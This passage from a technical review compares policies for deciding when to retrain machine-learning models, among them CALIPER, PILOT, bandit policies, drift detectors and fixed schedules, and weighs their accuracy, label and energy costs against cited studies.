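Reweighting lowered the average error in every reported combination of dataset, fault and measure. The estimates of current performance were usually the best available, but on the loan data, which also come from Lending Club, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1 when data were missing.

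Leest and colleagues also followed the subscriber model over 12 weeks with five simulated faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. Repairing the largest fault first would sometimes have been the wrong choice. In week 6, the subscriber profile table failed to match for many people, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how the system coded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity summary would have lowered F1.

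The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled for reasons that the inputs didn't reflect. Like the other label-free estimates, it assumes that subscribers with the same inputs still behave as they used to. The experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified the faults. When four faults occurred together and the method accounted for only some of them, its estimates of repair gains were still more accurate on average than assuming no gain, and they improved with each additional fault included. The method doesn't estimate the gain from retraining.

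### Waiting for enough new data

If retraining is the right remedy, the team still has to decide how long to wait. A model trained on a few days of data after a sudden change may fit noise, while a long wait keeps the failing model in service. The CALIPER test from *When to Retrain after Drift* is designed to detect when enough data have arrived, without training any candidate models. It suits time series in which the present largely determines what comes next, such as readings from a machine.

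After a drift alarm, CALIPER tries to predict each new reading from the one before it. It fits a simple linear rule to the readings since the alarm and gives more weight to past moments that resemble the present one:

weight = e^(−θr)

Here r is the distance between a past moment and the present one, divided by the average distance. At θ = 0, every past moment has the same weight. At θ = 16, the highest setting, a moment at a tenth of the average distance has a weight of 0.20, and one at half the average distance has 0.0003. CALIPER repeats the prediction at seven settings of θ and keeps a running total of the errors at each.

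Retraining starts when two conditions hold. First, there must be enough similar moments even at θ = 16. CALIPER calculates their effective number as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) and requires at least 3(d + 1), where d is the number of variables, so a car with five sensors needs at least 18. Second, the total error must never rise as θ increases. If the closest matches give the best predictions, similar situations now lead to similar results often enough for a model to learn the pattern.

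The researchers tested CALIPER on human motion recordings, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and simulated chaotic systems. They compared it with retraining on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings after each alarm, using four types of model on each dataset, for 16 combinations in total. The table shows how often each choice had the lowest average squared error when ADWIN raised the alarms. It also shows the most by which each choice's error exceeded the lowest in the same combination.

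| Data used for retraining | Lowest error (of 16) | Worst excess error |
|---|---|---|
| CALIPER's choice | 8 | 16% |
| 128 readings | 2 | 81% |
| 512 readings | 5 | 236% |
| 2,048 readings | 1 | 64% |

CALIPER was best in only half of the combinations, so the paper's summary that it consistently matches or exceeds the best fixed size is too strong. Its advantage was avoiding large mistakes. A fixed size of 512 readings would have worked well on the chaotic systems, but on the motion recordings it would have given a small neural network more than three times the error it had with CALIPER. The test added almost no running time.

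CALIPER can't tell the lender when to retrain, because its test looks for a pattern from one record to the next and one applicant's income doesn't determine the next applicant's. The lender also has to wait for loan outcomes, not just applications.

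## Learning when to retrain from past errors: time-series forecasting

The wait for correct answers is much shorter in forecasting than in lending. An electricity company that forecasts demand meters the demand anyway, so it learns the correct answer for every forecast, at a known time and at no extra cost. By contrast, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The label delay equals the forecast horizon, the stretch of time a forecast covers. Li, Liu and colleagues state in *Unmix Drift* (2026) that the complete answer to a forecast of H steps arrives only after H steps. With a horizon of 96 steps, the delay is one day for readings every 15 minutes, four days for hourly readings, and more than three months for daily exchange rates.

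Tests of forecasting systems have often ignored this delay. *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) criticises tests that score models on time steps already used to update them.

### How PILOT learns a trigger

With an error for every forecast, an operator can train a second, much smaller model to recognise when forecasts are about to get worse. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, built such a trigger and named it PILOT. It works in four steps:

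1. **Record errors.** The operator trains a forecasting model on the oldest 60–70% of the data and freezes it. The frozen model then makes forecasts for the next 5–10% of the data, and the operator records every error.
2. **Build the target.** For each moment in that stretch, PILOT subtracts the average squared error over the previous 48 hours from the average over the following 48 hours. If the error rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the target is 0.15.
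3. **Train the scorer.** A small neural network, the scorer, learns to predict this target from the errors known at that moment.
4. **Deploy.** The scorer stays fixed and gives a score at each new step. A high score starts a retraining.

The scorer's inputs come from five numbers computed at each step. The average signed error shows whether forecasts run too high or too low, and the average absolute and squared errors show how far off they are. The other two numbers summarise the errors of the last 20 steps as a baseline. PILOT takes the average, maximum and latest value of each number over the last 24 steps, which gives the scorer 15 inputs. None of them depends on the type of forecasting model, so PILOT can work with any.

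PILOT retrains when the score is more than one standard deviation above the average of its past scores and at least 100 hours have passed since the last retraining. The model continues from its current state and trains on the latest 1,000 readings. The score limit is relative, as in Modyn's automatic drift rule. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of them would exceed the limit even if nothing were wrong, so PILOT relies heavily on the 100-hour wait to prevent needless retraining.

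The forecast horizon also limits what the trigger can achieve. On hourly data, the errors that can be fully measured over the next 48 hours come from forecasts the model has already issued, which retraining can't improve. Retraining helps only if the decline continues beyond that period.

In the paper's formulas, the retrained model makes the forecast right after the one whose error triggered the retraining. In live hourly use, that forecast would have gone out 95 hours before the error could be calculated. Kwak and colleagues state that PILOT uses only completed errors, but they don't explain how the experiments handled this gap. If the experiments ignored it, every policy that retrained would have had an unfair advantage over never retraining.

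### Errors and retrainings on eight datasets

The researchers used eight standard forecasting datasets. Four contain readings from electricity transformers, two hourly and two every 15 minutes. The others cover electricity use, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. Three models forecast the next 96 readings from the last 96: DLinear, a linear model; iTransformer, a Transformer; and TimesNet, a convolutional network.

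The baselines for PILOT included a fixed schedule, the cost-based methods CARA and UPF, and the drift detectors ADWIN and KSWIN, which both monitored the forecast errors. KSWIN applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to recent errors. The table gives the squared error averaged over the eight datasets, with the average number of retrainings in brackets.

| Policy | DLinear | iTransformer | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
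| Never retrain | 0.295 (0) | 0.286 (0) | 0.360 (0) |
| Fixed schedule | 0.286 (21) | 0.275 (21) | 0.315 (21) |
| ADWIN | 0.288 (11) | 0.274 (12) | 0.316 (12) |
| KSWIN | 0.286 (30) | 0.280 (30) | 0.320 (31) |
| CARA | 0.291 (11) | 0.279 (9) | 0.324 (8) |
| UPF | 0.288 (15) | 0.277 (14) | 0.317 (16) |
| PILOT | 0.286 (20) | 0.271 (18) | 0.316 (17) |

PILOT had the best average rank with all three models, but its advantage in error was small. Compared with the fixed schedule, its error was 0.2% lower with DLinear, 1.4% lower with iTransformer and 0.3% higher with TimesNet. ADWIN's error was within about 1% of PILOT's, and it retrained 26% to 47% less often.

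Kwak and colleagues report that PILOT's error was significantly lower in 14 of 18 comparisons. Each comparison used three random starts on each of the eight datasets. Repeated runs on the same data aren't independent evidence, so these tests overstate how certain the advantage is.

PILOT also failed badly in one case, forecasting exchange rates with iTransformer, where it retrained about 21 times and ended with 20% higher error than the model that never retrained. The data have one reading a day, so each of PILOT's 48-hour windows holds only two errors, which makes the target very noisy.

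The fixed schedule may have retrained more often than it needed to. Its interval could be 50, 100 or 200 readings, and every policy had to wait 100 hours between retrainings. On the 15-minute data, even 200 readings last only 50 hours, so the schedule apparently retrained 35 times, as often as the wait allowed. A slower schedule might have matched PILOT's 15 to 22 retrainings on this data, but the researchers didn't test one.

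Retraining less often saved computing time. On one of the 15-minute datasets, retraining TimesNet took 49 seconds in total with PILOT and 102 seconds with the fixed schedule, with nearly the same error. The saving is tiny because one retraining of these models takes between 0.2 and 3 seconds. It would matter for a company that forecasts very many series or uses much larger models.

### Measuring whether a trigger fires at the right time

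A policy can have a low error because it retrains often or because it retrains at the right moments. To separate the two, Kwak and colleagues marked the moments when the frozen model's forecasts were getting worse, using the same comparison of future and recent errors as in PILOT's target. An unbroken run of such moments is a degradation episode. They then measured:

- **Trigger precision:** the share of a policy's triggers that fired during an episode.
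- **Episode hit rate:** the share of episodes in which the policy fired at least once.
- **Detection lag:** the time from the start of a caught episode to the trigger. The datasets have different intervals between readings, so the researchers ranked the policies on each dataset, with 1 as the fastest, and averaged the ranks.

If a policy fires ten times and seven of those triggers fall during episodes, its precision is 70%. If there were 20 episodes and the seven triggers fell in six of them, its hit rate is 30%.

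| Policy | Trigger precision | Episode hit rate | Average lag rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 48% | 42% | 3.5 |
| ADWIN | 52% | 24% | 3.7 |
| KSWIN | 51% | 57% | 2.7 |
| CARA | 59% | 23% | 4.6 |
| UPF | 44% | 35% | 4.0 |
| PILOT | 71% | 47% | 2.4 |

PILOT was the most precise and the fastest, and only KSWIN, which retrained far more often, caught more episodes of degradation. But the fixed schedule, which ignores the data, still triggered retraining during an episode 48% of the time. About half of all moments must therefore count as degradation, because any rise in error qualifies, however small. The measures also favour PILOT because its scorer was trained to predict the quantity that defines an episode.

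The researchers also compared PILOT with a schedule that retrained DLinear the same number of times on each dataset, spread evenly over the test period. PILOT had the lower error on seven of the eight datasets, which looks like strong evidence that it times retraining well, but the result conflicts with the main experiment. On the first transformer dataset, the evenly spread schedule retrained about 17 times and had an error of 0.562. The fixed schedule in the main experiment, which was also evenly spaced, retrained 16 times and had an error of 0.451. The paper doesn't explain why the errors of two such similar schedules differ by about a quarter.

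### A scorer trained on a model that never changes

The scorer learns from the errors of a frozen model, but in deployment each retraining replaces that model. A pattern of errors that preceded a decline in the old model may not predict one in the new model.

Kwak and colleagues checked for this by dividing each test period into ten parts. In each part, they measured the correlation between the score and how much the current model's error would later rise if the model were not replaced. The average correlation was positive in every part for all three forecasting models, and it didn't decline steadily as retrainings accumulated.

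High scores therefore continued to precede rising errors. As with CARA's staleness cost, though, errors can rise just because the task has become harder, which retraining can't fix.

Another of their experiments suggests that predicting a rise in error isn't enough to decide when to retrain. They removed the scorer and triggered retraining from the true future rise in error, which no live system could know. With TimesNet, this gave a higher error than PILOT on seven of the eight datasets, and the average across all eight was 2.6% higher. Kwak and colleagues suggest that PILOT does better because the scorer smooths out noise in the target. Another explanation is that a coming rise in error doesn't reliably predict whether retraining will help.

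A better target might be the gain from retraining. The researchers calculated it by retraining the model at past moments and comparing its later errors with those of the unchanged model. They then sorted the gains into three classes and trained the scorer to predict the class. The error fell by 0.6% with TimesNet but rose by 0.7% with DLinear and 1.7% with iTransformer. Sorting the gains into classes discards most of the information about their size, and the researchers didn't test a scorer that predicts the exact gain.

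### Policies that learn from the effects of updates

A contextual bandit is a learning method that picks one of several actions based on a description of the current situation and learns only from the reward of that action. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* uses one to decide when to update its flight-delay model. After each batch of 200 flights, the bandit receives measures of drift and recent performance, then either waits or updates the model with one training pass over the latest labelled batch.

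The policy predicts the reward of each action as a weighted sum of these measures. It adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in similar situations, so that it keeps exploring, and picks the action with the higher total. Unlike PILOT, it can learn whether its updates help, but it made only about nine per run, so it had few chances to learn this.

The researchers compared the bandit with a fixed schedule that updated every 64 batches, about as often as the bandit did. The bandit had a higher F1 score and used 30.6% less computing time. The shorter time is weak evidence that the bandit made good decisions, since both policies carried out about the same number of identical updates. The bandit's updates took 0.27 seconds in total, so the schedule's must have taken about 0.39, and a difference of a tenth of a second could easily be noise.

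The gain in F1 is also hard to interpret. The bandit caught 60% of delayed flights and the schedule caught 50%, but these figures varied by 9 to 13 points between runs. The bandit's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on delayed flights and on punctual flights, was 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test label delay, the researchers held labels back for up to ten batches. The bandit still updated the model about as often as it did without the delay, and the F1 score rose from 0.206 to 0.223. Delayed labels should not improve a model, so the rise probably reflects chance.

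The choice of reward mattered much more. When the researchers rewarded improvements in accuracy instead of F1, the bandit made 169 updates per run instead of 8, and F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. Fewer than one flight in five was late, so accuracy depended mostly on the flights that were on time.

*AMUSE* (Chislett, Vallejos and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy by trial and error in a simulator that covers many ways the correct answers might drift. The reward for an update is the new model's accuracy minus the old one's, less a penalty. The simulated models change after each update, so the policy doesn't have PILOT's frozen-model problem.

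They then tested it on 50 other simulated streams of 500 steps, where drift was stronger than in the training simulator and could also be sudden. With about 26 updates per stream, the policy was on average 1.5 points more accurate than the same number of evenly spaced updates. It was 0.8 points more accurate than DDM, a standard detector that monitors the error rate, with about the same number of updates. Labels arrived immediately in these simulations.

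### What learning adds to a tuned threshold

A trigger based on forecast errors can be a fixed rule instead of a learned one. In *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrain the model when the average of the latest errors exceeds the average since the last full retraining by more than a set number of standard errors. Kwak and colleagues cite this rule but didn't test PILOT against it or against a plain limit on the error, so their results don't show that learning beats a well-tuned threshold. ADWIN and KSWIN, the closest substitutes in their experiment, came within 1% of PILOT's average error in three of six cases.

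A learned trigger may save the work of tuning. PILOT used the same limit for all eight datasets and three models, whereas the flight-delay researchers found that a drift threshold tuned on flights had to be retuned to work reliably on electricity prices. But PILOT's failure on exchange rates shows that its other settings, such as the 48-hour windows, don't suit every dataset.

PILOT also needs less history than methods that learn from past retrainings. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model*, operators usually have at most 10 to 20 past models and datasets, too few for most methods that learn a policy from records. PILOT needs only one past model, because every time step after its training data supplies an example. But these examples overlap heavily. Two forecasts issued an hour apart share 95 of their 96 target hours, so a thousand examples contain far less information than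 a thousand separate cases. If the errors hardly rose during the recorded period, the scorer has little decline to learn from.

A trigger can respond promptly to a change and still start retraining too early to help. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) studied models that forecast the load on computer servers. In one case, drift triggered retraining when there was too little data from after the change for the model to learn the new pattern. The researchers concluded that periodic retraining suits some series better.

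An operator may not need a retraining trigger where demand is stable. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) compared retraining schedules over a year for ten models trained on sales from Walmart and from 46 online retailers. Models that were never retrained generally had errors less than 5% higher than those retrained every week, and they used up to 90% less computing time. On the online sales, retraining less often made the forecasts more accurate. An operator can run the same comparison on its own past data before building a trigger. If a model that is never retrained does almost as well as one retrained weekly, there is little to gain from better timing.

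## Energy and compute saved by triggered retraining: predicting failures in data centres

Few comparisons of retraining policies measure the energy saved. Modyn's developers only counted trainings, and PILOT saved only seconds of computing time. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* measured electricity use for models that predict failures in data centres. Some predict which hard disks will fail, so that staff can replace them before losing data. Others predict which computing jobs will fail, so that the operator can stop them before they waste machine time. Both kinds of model decline as staff upgrade hardware and users submit different work.

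The study used three public datasets.

| Dataset | Period covered | Prediction | Records | Failures | Retraining schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze, a storage company | 12 months of 2015 | Will this disk fail tomorrow? | 7 million | 0.05% | Monthly |
| Google | 29 days in 2011 | Will this job fail? | 625,000 | 1.5% | Daily |
| Alibaba | Two months in 2020 | Will this job fail? | 701,000 | 34.5% | Weekly |

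The disk model uses 19 readings from each disk's self-monitoring system, such as its read error rate. The job models use what the user requested, such as memory, and what the job consumed in its first five minutes. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the first half of each dataset and tested it on the second half, one period at a time. They scored each model by AUROC, which measures how well it ranks failures above non-failures.

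### What the energy study measured

The researchers compared two ways of choosing the training data. A full-history model trains on everything up to the present. A sliding-window model adds the latest period and drops the oldest, so its training set stays about the same size. They also compared scheduled retraining with three triggers. Each trigger applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the training data and the latest inputs, and none needs labels:

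- **KS-ALL** uses every input.
- **KS-PCA** first compresses the inputs into fewer variables that keep 95% of the variation.
- **KS-FI** uses only the inputs that matter more than average to the model's predictions.

With scheduled retraining, training on a sliding window used up to 25% less energy than training on the full history. The sliding window's AUROC was the same on Backblaze and about one point higher on Alibaba. On Google, the full history raised AUROC by at most 1.5 points and used 130 to 222 kilojoules (kJ) more. Google's records cover only 29 days, so the model may still have had too little data.

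The next table compares the schedule with the best trigger for each dataset, both with a sliding window. The researchers estimated annual energy use by scaling up measurements from six months (Backblaze), one month (Alibaba) and two weeks (Google). The figures for one training and one drift check are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the measured totals by the number of periods.

| Dataset | Best trigger | One training | One drift check | Year on schedule | Year with trigger | Saving |
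|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze | KS-FI | 1 kJ | 0.02 kJ | 12.6 kJ | 11.8 kJ | 6% |
| Alibaba | KS-FI | 40 kJ | 0.1 kJ | 2,300 kJ | 1,300 kJ | 44% |
| Google | KS-ALL | 30 kJ | 0.1 kJ | 11,100 kJ | 10,200 kJ | 8% |

A check uses between a three-hundredth and a sixtieth of the energy needed to train the model once, so even on Backblaze a trigger recovers the energy its checks use if it prevents one retraining in 60. Training the Backblaze model takes little energy because the researchers kept only ten normal records for each failure, which left about 19,000 of the 3.5 million records in the first half of the data.

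The yearly estimates assume that the rest of the year resembles the measured weeks or months. They also count the first training again each time the measured period repeats, 26 times for Google. Both policies need that training, so counting it repeatedly understates the percentage saved on retraining itself.

The absolute savings are tiny. The 900 kJ saved on Google is a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, which would boil less than three litres of water. The saving on Backblaze would run a 10-watt bulb for 80 seconds.

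### How a poorly chosen detector loses the saving

The researchers conclude that triggered retraining usually saves energy, but only with a well-chosen detector. On the Google data, KS-PCA and KS-FI used more energy than daily retraining because their constant alarms triggered nearly as many retrainings, and the checks added a little more, though less than 0.3% of the energy. KS-FI also sometimes lowered AUROC by about one point.

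Google's cluster ran about 22,000 jobs a day, which helps to explain the alarms. With samples that large, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level detects a difference of about one percentage point in a single input. For example, it raises an alarm if 41% of today's jobs request less than a gigabyte of memory, compared with 40% of past jobs.

On Alibaba, KS-ALL never raised an alarm, so it saved almost all the retraining energy, but its AUROC was at least four points lower than that of the other policies. None of the three triggers worked on all three datasets, and the savings in the table are those of the best trigger on each. An operator choosing a trigger in advance could easily have picked one that saved nothing.

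Omar, Bogner and colleagues (2024), in *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?*, measured the energy used by seven detectors that track a model's errors, using synthetic data with drift at known points. KSWIN used the most energy, about three times as much as Page–Hinkley, which used the least. When the drift was sudden, 93% of KSWIN's runs ended in a correct alarm, compared with 8% of Page–Hinkley's. HDDM_W was right in about 60% of runs and used little more energy than Page–Hinkley. Omar and colleagues argue that false alarms are much worse than missed ones for energy use, because each false alarm can start a retraining. This comparison leaves out the mistakes a model makes after a missed alarm.

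Some detectors use more compute than they save. *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three label-based detectors on failure data from the same three companies. The table gives the results for random forests on two of the datasets. Training time includes the time spent detecting drift.

| Policy | Disks: retrainings | Disks: training time | Disks: AUROC | Google jobs: retrainings | Google jobs: training time | Google jobs: AUROC |
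|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0 | 5 min | 86% | 0 | 17 min | 96% |
| Every period | 17 | 102 min | 90% | 13 | 300 min | 97% |
| DDM | 3 | 35 min | 90% | 3 | 85 min | 97% |
| STEPD | 11 | 86 min | 90% | 10 | 223 min | 97% |
| PERM | 1 | 117 min | 86% | 7 | 177 min | 97% |

DDM matched the AUROC of scheduled retraining in about a third of the time. PERM retrained the disk model only once but took longer than retraining every period, because it trains extra models on reshuffled data to test for drift. Counting only retrainings would have made PERM look like the best trigger for disks.

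DDM needs a label for every record. Data centres get these labels quickly, because their logs show whether a disk failed or a job finished. On this kind of data, a trigger based on measured errors may therefore save more energy and compute than a label-free one.

### McUDI: checking only the inputs the model uses

KS-FI works in the same way as an earlier drift indicator by the same lead author. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *McUDI*, set out to reduce the false alarms that come from inputs the model barely uses. Their method has three steps:

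1. It ranks the inputs by how much each one helps the random forest to separate failures from non-failures.
2. It keeps the inputs that score above the average. The disk model kept about 7 of 19 and the Google job model about 9 of 15.
3. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to these inputs only, at a test level of 5%.

The method also reduces labelling. Scheduled retraining requires a label for every record from every period, whereas with McUDI, people label a period only if its inputs have drifted. Other periods resemble data the model has already seen, so the researchers leave them out of the training set.

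| Task | Policy | Average retrainings | Labels needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks, weekly | Schedule | 25 of 25 | 4,005,978 | 91% |
| Disks, weekly | McUDI | 23.4 of 25 | 3,745,919 | 91% |
| Google jobs, daily | Schedule | 14 of 14 | 333,982 | 87% |
| Google jobs, daily | McUDI | 12.5 of 14 | 304,326 | 86% |

McUDI saved about 260,000 of the disk labels (6%) and 30,000 of the job labels (9%). The labels in these datasets come from the logs, so the saving would matter only in a service where engineers have to diagnose each failure themselves. Labelling the remaining 3.7 million disk records by hand, at ten seconds each, would take one person about five years of full-time work.

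On disks, McUDI raised no alarm in 44% of the weeks in which the error rate had not risen significantly, compared with 9% for a test on all inputs. On jobs, McUDI raised no alarm on only 1% of such days. The test on all inputs also triggered slightly fewer retrainings of the job model (11.9), with the same AUROC. The disk model that was never retrained reached an AUROC of 90%, so 25 retrainings added about one point.

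*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a later detector developed with the telecoms company Ericsson to save labels. CDSeer sorts the latest 1,000 records into about ten groups, asks an expert to label one record from each, and spreads those labels to similar records. It then trains a second model on these labelled records and raises an alarm when the two models' predictions start to differ more often.

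CDSeer needed labels for only 0.8% of Google's jobs. With CDSeer, the deployed model was 97.33% accurate, compared with 97.37% when a detector used every label and 96.91% with no detector. But about 97% of the records in this version of the data belong to one class, so always guessing that class would be nearly as accurate. Only 18% of CDSeer's alarms on these data matched those of a detector that had all the labels.

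*Prepared for the Unknown* replaced monthly retraining with a drift trigger for 16 forecasts of processor and memory use at the Dutch bank ING. The trigger avoided 50% to 67% of retrainings, or three to four per forecast over about half a year. Average error rose by less than 1%, but one machine's memory forecasts became 19% worse. That machine's load changed in short bursts, and the detector stops checking for a while after each alarm.

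### The full account

A trigger's net saving has several parts:

net saving = retrainings avoided × (training + labelling + validation) − monitoring − cost of extra errors while the old model stays in service

The energy figures cover only training and monitoring, and the effects they leave out can easily be larger. If the Google model misses one job that is going to fail, and the job runs for an extra hour on a server that draws 250 watts, that hour uses as much electricity as the best trigger saved in a year.

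The saving in validation work could also matter more than the saving in electricity. At ING, a data scientist has to check each retrained model before it goes into service, so the researchers decided against retraining immediately after an alarm. If a check takes an hour, avoiding three retrainings saves three hours of a data scientist's work for each forecast.

The table lists what each study measured.

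| Study | Training | Monitoring | Labelling | Validation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* | Energy | Energy | – | – | AUROC |
| Lyu and colleagues | Time | Time | – | – | AUROC |
| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues | Retrainings | – | Labels | – | AUROC |
| Pham and colleagues | – | – | Labels | – | Accuracy |
| *Prepared for the Unknown* | Retrainings | – | – | – | Forecast error |
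| Sadeghian and colleagues | Assumed price | Assumed price per alert | – | Delay from trials | Wrong predictions |

Only Sadeghian and colleagues put several terms in one unit, the cost of a wrong prediction, and they assumed the relative costs. They set an alert at 5% of the cost of a retraining and restoring the old model at 20%. Each new model must pass a two-stage trial on live cases before it replaces the old one. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, dropping the trial gave a better total on 11 of 13 data streams, probably because the trial delayed useful models.

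### Continued training of language models

Retraining large models less often could save far more energy. Omar and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3 once, about 400,000 times the yearly estimate for Google's daily schedule.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured how much computation continuing to train a language model saves over training a new one from scratch. They used 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 and models with 3 billion parameters. They trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of data, on a combined 1.16 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The continued model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and about 3 billion from each later month, for a total of 440 billion, and so used 2.6 times less computation than the seven models combined.

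The table shows how much worse each approach predicted held-out text than a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. The measure is the difference in log loss, so lower is better.

| Approach | Tokens (billions) | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models from scratch | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| Continued, new text only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
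| Continued, half old text | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Continued, half old text | 220 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |

The models in the last two rows also took smaller learning steps as the years passed. Training only on new text made the model forget older pages, whereas the failure predictors lost little by dropping old data. Mixing in old text nearly removed the forgetting, and on current and future months the resulting models still did better than those trained from scratch.

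Part of that advantage came from extra training. By 2024 the 440-billion-token model had been trained on twice as much text as the last from-scratch model. With equal amounts of text (last row), continued training did worse in all three columns, though it took about a fifth of the computation.

The from-scratch models did better on documentation for NumPy, an old programming library, while training on new text alone worked better for PyTorch, a newer library that changes quickly. On 22 general tasks, the from-scratch models averaged 50.6%, compared with 49.3% for the 440-billion-token model that mixed in old text. No method beat retraining from scratch on every test.

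Li and colleagues didn't use a trigger. They updated the continued model every month, whether or not the web had changed much, so the whole saving came from reusing the old model. A trigger that skipped half of the updates would save another 165 billion tokens if the remaining updates didn't need longer training to catch up.

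## Fixed schedules against triggers: a comparison over 3,933 runs

In the energy studies, each policy could retrain as often as its rule required. Many teams can retrain only a few times, a limit called the retraining budget. Each new model must also be trained and checked before it goes into service, so there is a deployment delay between the decision to retrain and the new model's first live prediction. Sawan Dasari varied the budget and the delay in 3,933 simulated runs for *When to Retrain*, published in August 2026. For models that stay frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule usually did better than two popular triggers.

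### The simulated streams

In each run, a model predicts one case after another and learns the correct answer right after each prediction. The synthetic streams have 10,000 cases, each with ten random numbers as inputs and a yes-or-no label. A set of weights determines the label, so changing the weights causes concept shift and leaves the inputs alone. The drift starts at case 5,000 and takes one of three forms:

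- Abrupt drift replaces the old weights at once.
- Gradual drift moves from the old weights to the new ones over 1,000 cases.
- Recurring drift switches between old and new weights every 1,000 cases.

Dasari also used two real datasets, the Lending Club loans and LUFlow, which contains records of network traffic that a model classifies as harmless or malicious. He built three streams of 50,000 cases from each dataset by joining data that differed, such as loans from different years, and then added the same three kinds of artificial drift.

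Every run used a logistic regression and a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream. In the main runs the deployment delay was 11, 105 or 520 cases. During the delay the old model kept predicting, and no other retraining could start. Each policy ran once with a static model and once with a model that also adjusted its weights slightly after every labelled example.

### How the two triggers work

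The error-threshold trigger starts retraining when the error rate over the last 200 predictions is above a threshold and some budget remains.

For the synthetic data, Dasari set the threshold at 27%, because the model was wrong 23.8% of the time before the drift. At that error rate, a window of 200 predictions contains about 48 errors, with a standard deviation of 6, and 55 errors are enough to set off the trigger. A model that is working normally would therefore exceed the threshold in about one window out of eight.

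ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is the drift detector that Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. Its user doesn't have to guess how long the window should be, because the window grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change:

1. ADWIN adds the newest error to a window of past ones.
2. It cuts the window into an older and a newer part in many different places, and compares the error rates of the two parts at each cut.
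3. If any gap is too large to be a plausible accident, it signals a change and drops the older part.

In the simplest version, a gap is too large if it exceeds

√[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

Here n₀ is the number of results, correct or incorrect, recorded in the older part, n₁ is the number in the newer part, n is their sum, and δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. Dasari set δ to 0.002 and lists a window size of 500. For a window of 500 split in half, m is 125 and the gap must exceed 23.5 percentage points.

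### Models that update on every example

When the model updated on every labelled example, the choice of policy hardly mattered. Accuracy after the drift was between 77.1% and 77.4% for all four policies on the synthetic data, between 95.7% and 96.2% on the network traffic, and between 70.2% and 71.5% on the loans. Never retraining gave the highest accuracy on the synthetic data and the loans.

Dasari called a difference meaningful only if it exceeded both two percentage points and half the standard deviation of the paired differences. The four policies make six pairs, so three kinds of drift and three datasets give 54 comparisons. None of the 54 differences was meaningful, including the 27 between never retraining and another policy.

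By the time a trigger fires, a model of this kind has already adapted. A full retraining can do harm, because it discards what the model had learned and starts again from a small batch of recent cases. On the loan data, retraining on a fixed schedule ended 1.3 points behind never retraining.

Some organisations can't update this way. The security policies of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, require manual checks before a model learns from live data, according to Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*. A lender that waits years for its labels would gain little from a model that adapts as soon as each label arrives.

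### Static models

With static models, the policies differed widely. The table gives accuracy after drift began, averaged over all budgets and delays. The fourth column is the average of the first three.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring | All synthetic | Network traffic | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
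| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

On the synthetic data, the schedule beat both triggers by about 9 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift, and the differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The threshold trigger led by 4 points under recurring drift, but that gap was not significant (p = 0.14 after correction). On the loan data, the schedule led under every kind of drift, and its results varied about a third as much as the threshold trigger's.

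The gaps are large partly because the simulated changes were severe. After the drift, the frozen model classified only 29% of the network traffic correctly, which is worse than random guessing. On the school portraits in *Drift Happens*, frozen models lost about 14 points at most on average, which leaves much less for any policy to recover.

The results for recurring drift may also be distorted because the fixed schedule retrains at the same interval as the drift. A budget of 10 over 10,000 cases means retraining every 1,000 cases, and the weights also switch every 1,000 cases. If the retrainings fell exactly on the switches, each new model learned the rule that had just ended and went into service as the other rule returned. An interval of 900 or 1,100 cases would have shown whether the triggers still led without this overlap.

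### Where the retrainings went

The threshold trigger usually fired too early. Across the static runs, it used 66–77% of its budget before the drift began, when there was nothing to repair, while the schedule used about half. With the shortest delay under abrupt drift, the trigger used its entire budget before the drift, an average of 11.7 retrainings across the three budgets, and its accuracy of 49.3% was almost the same as without retraining.

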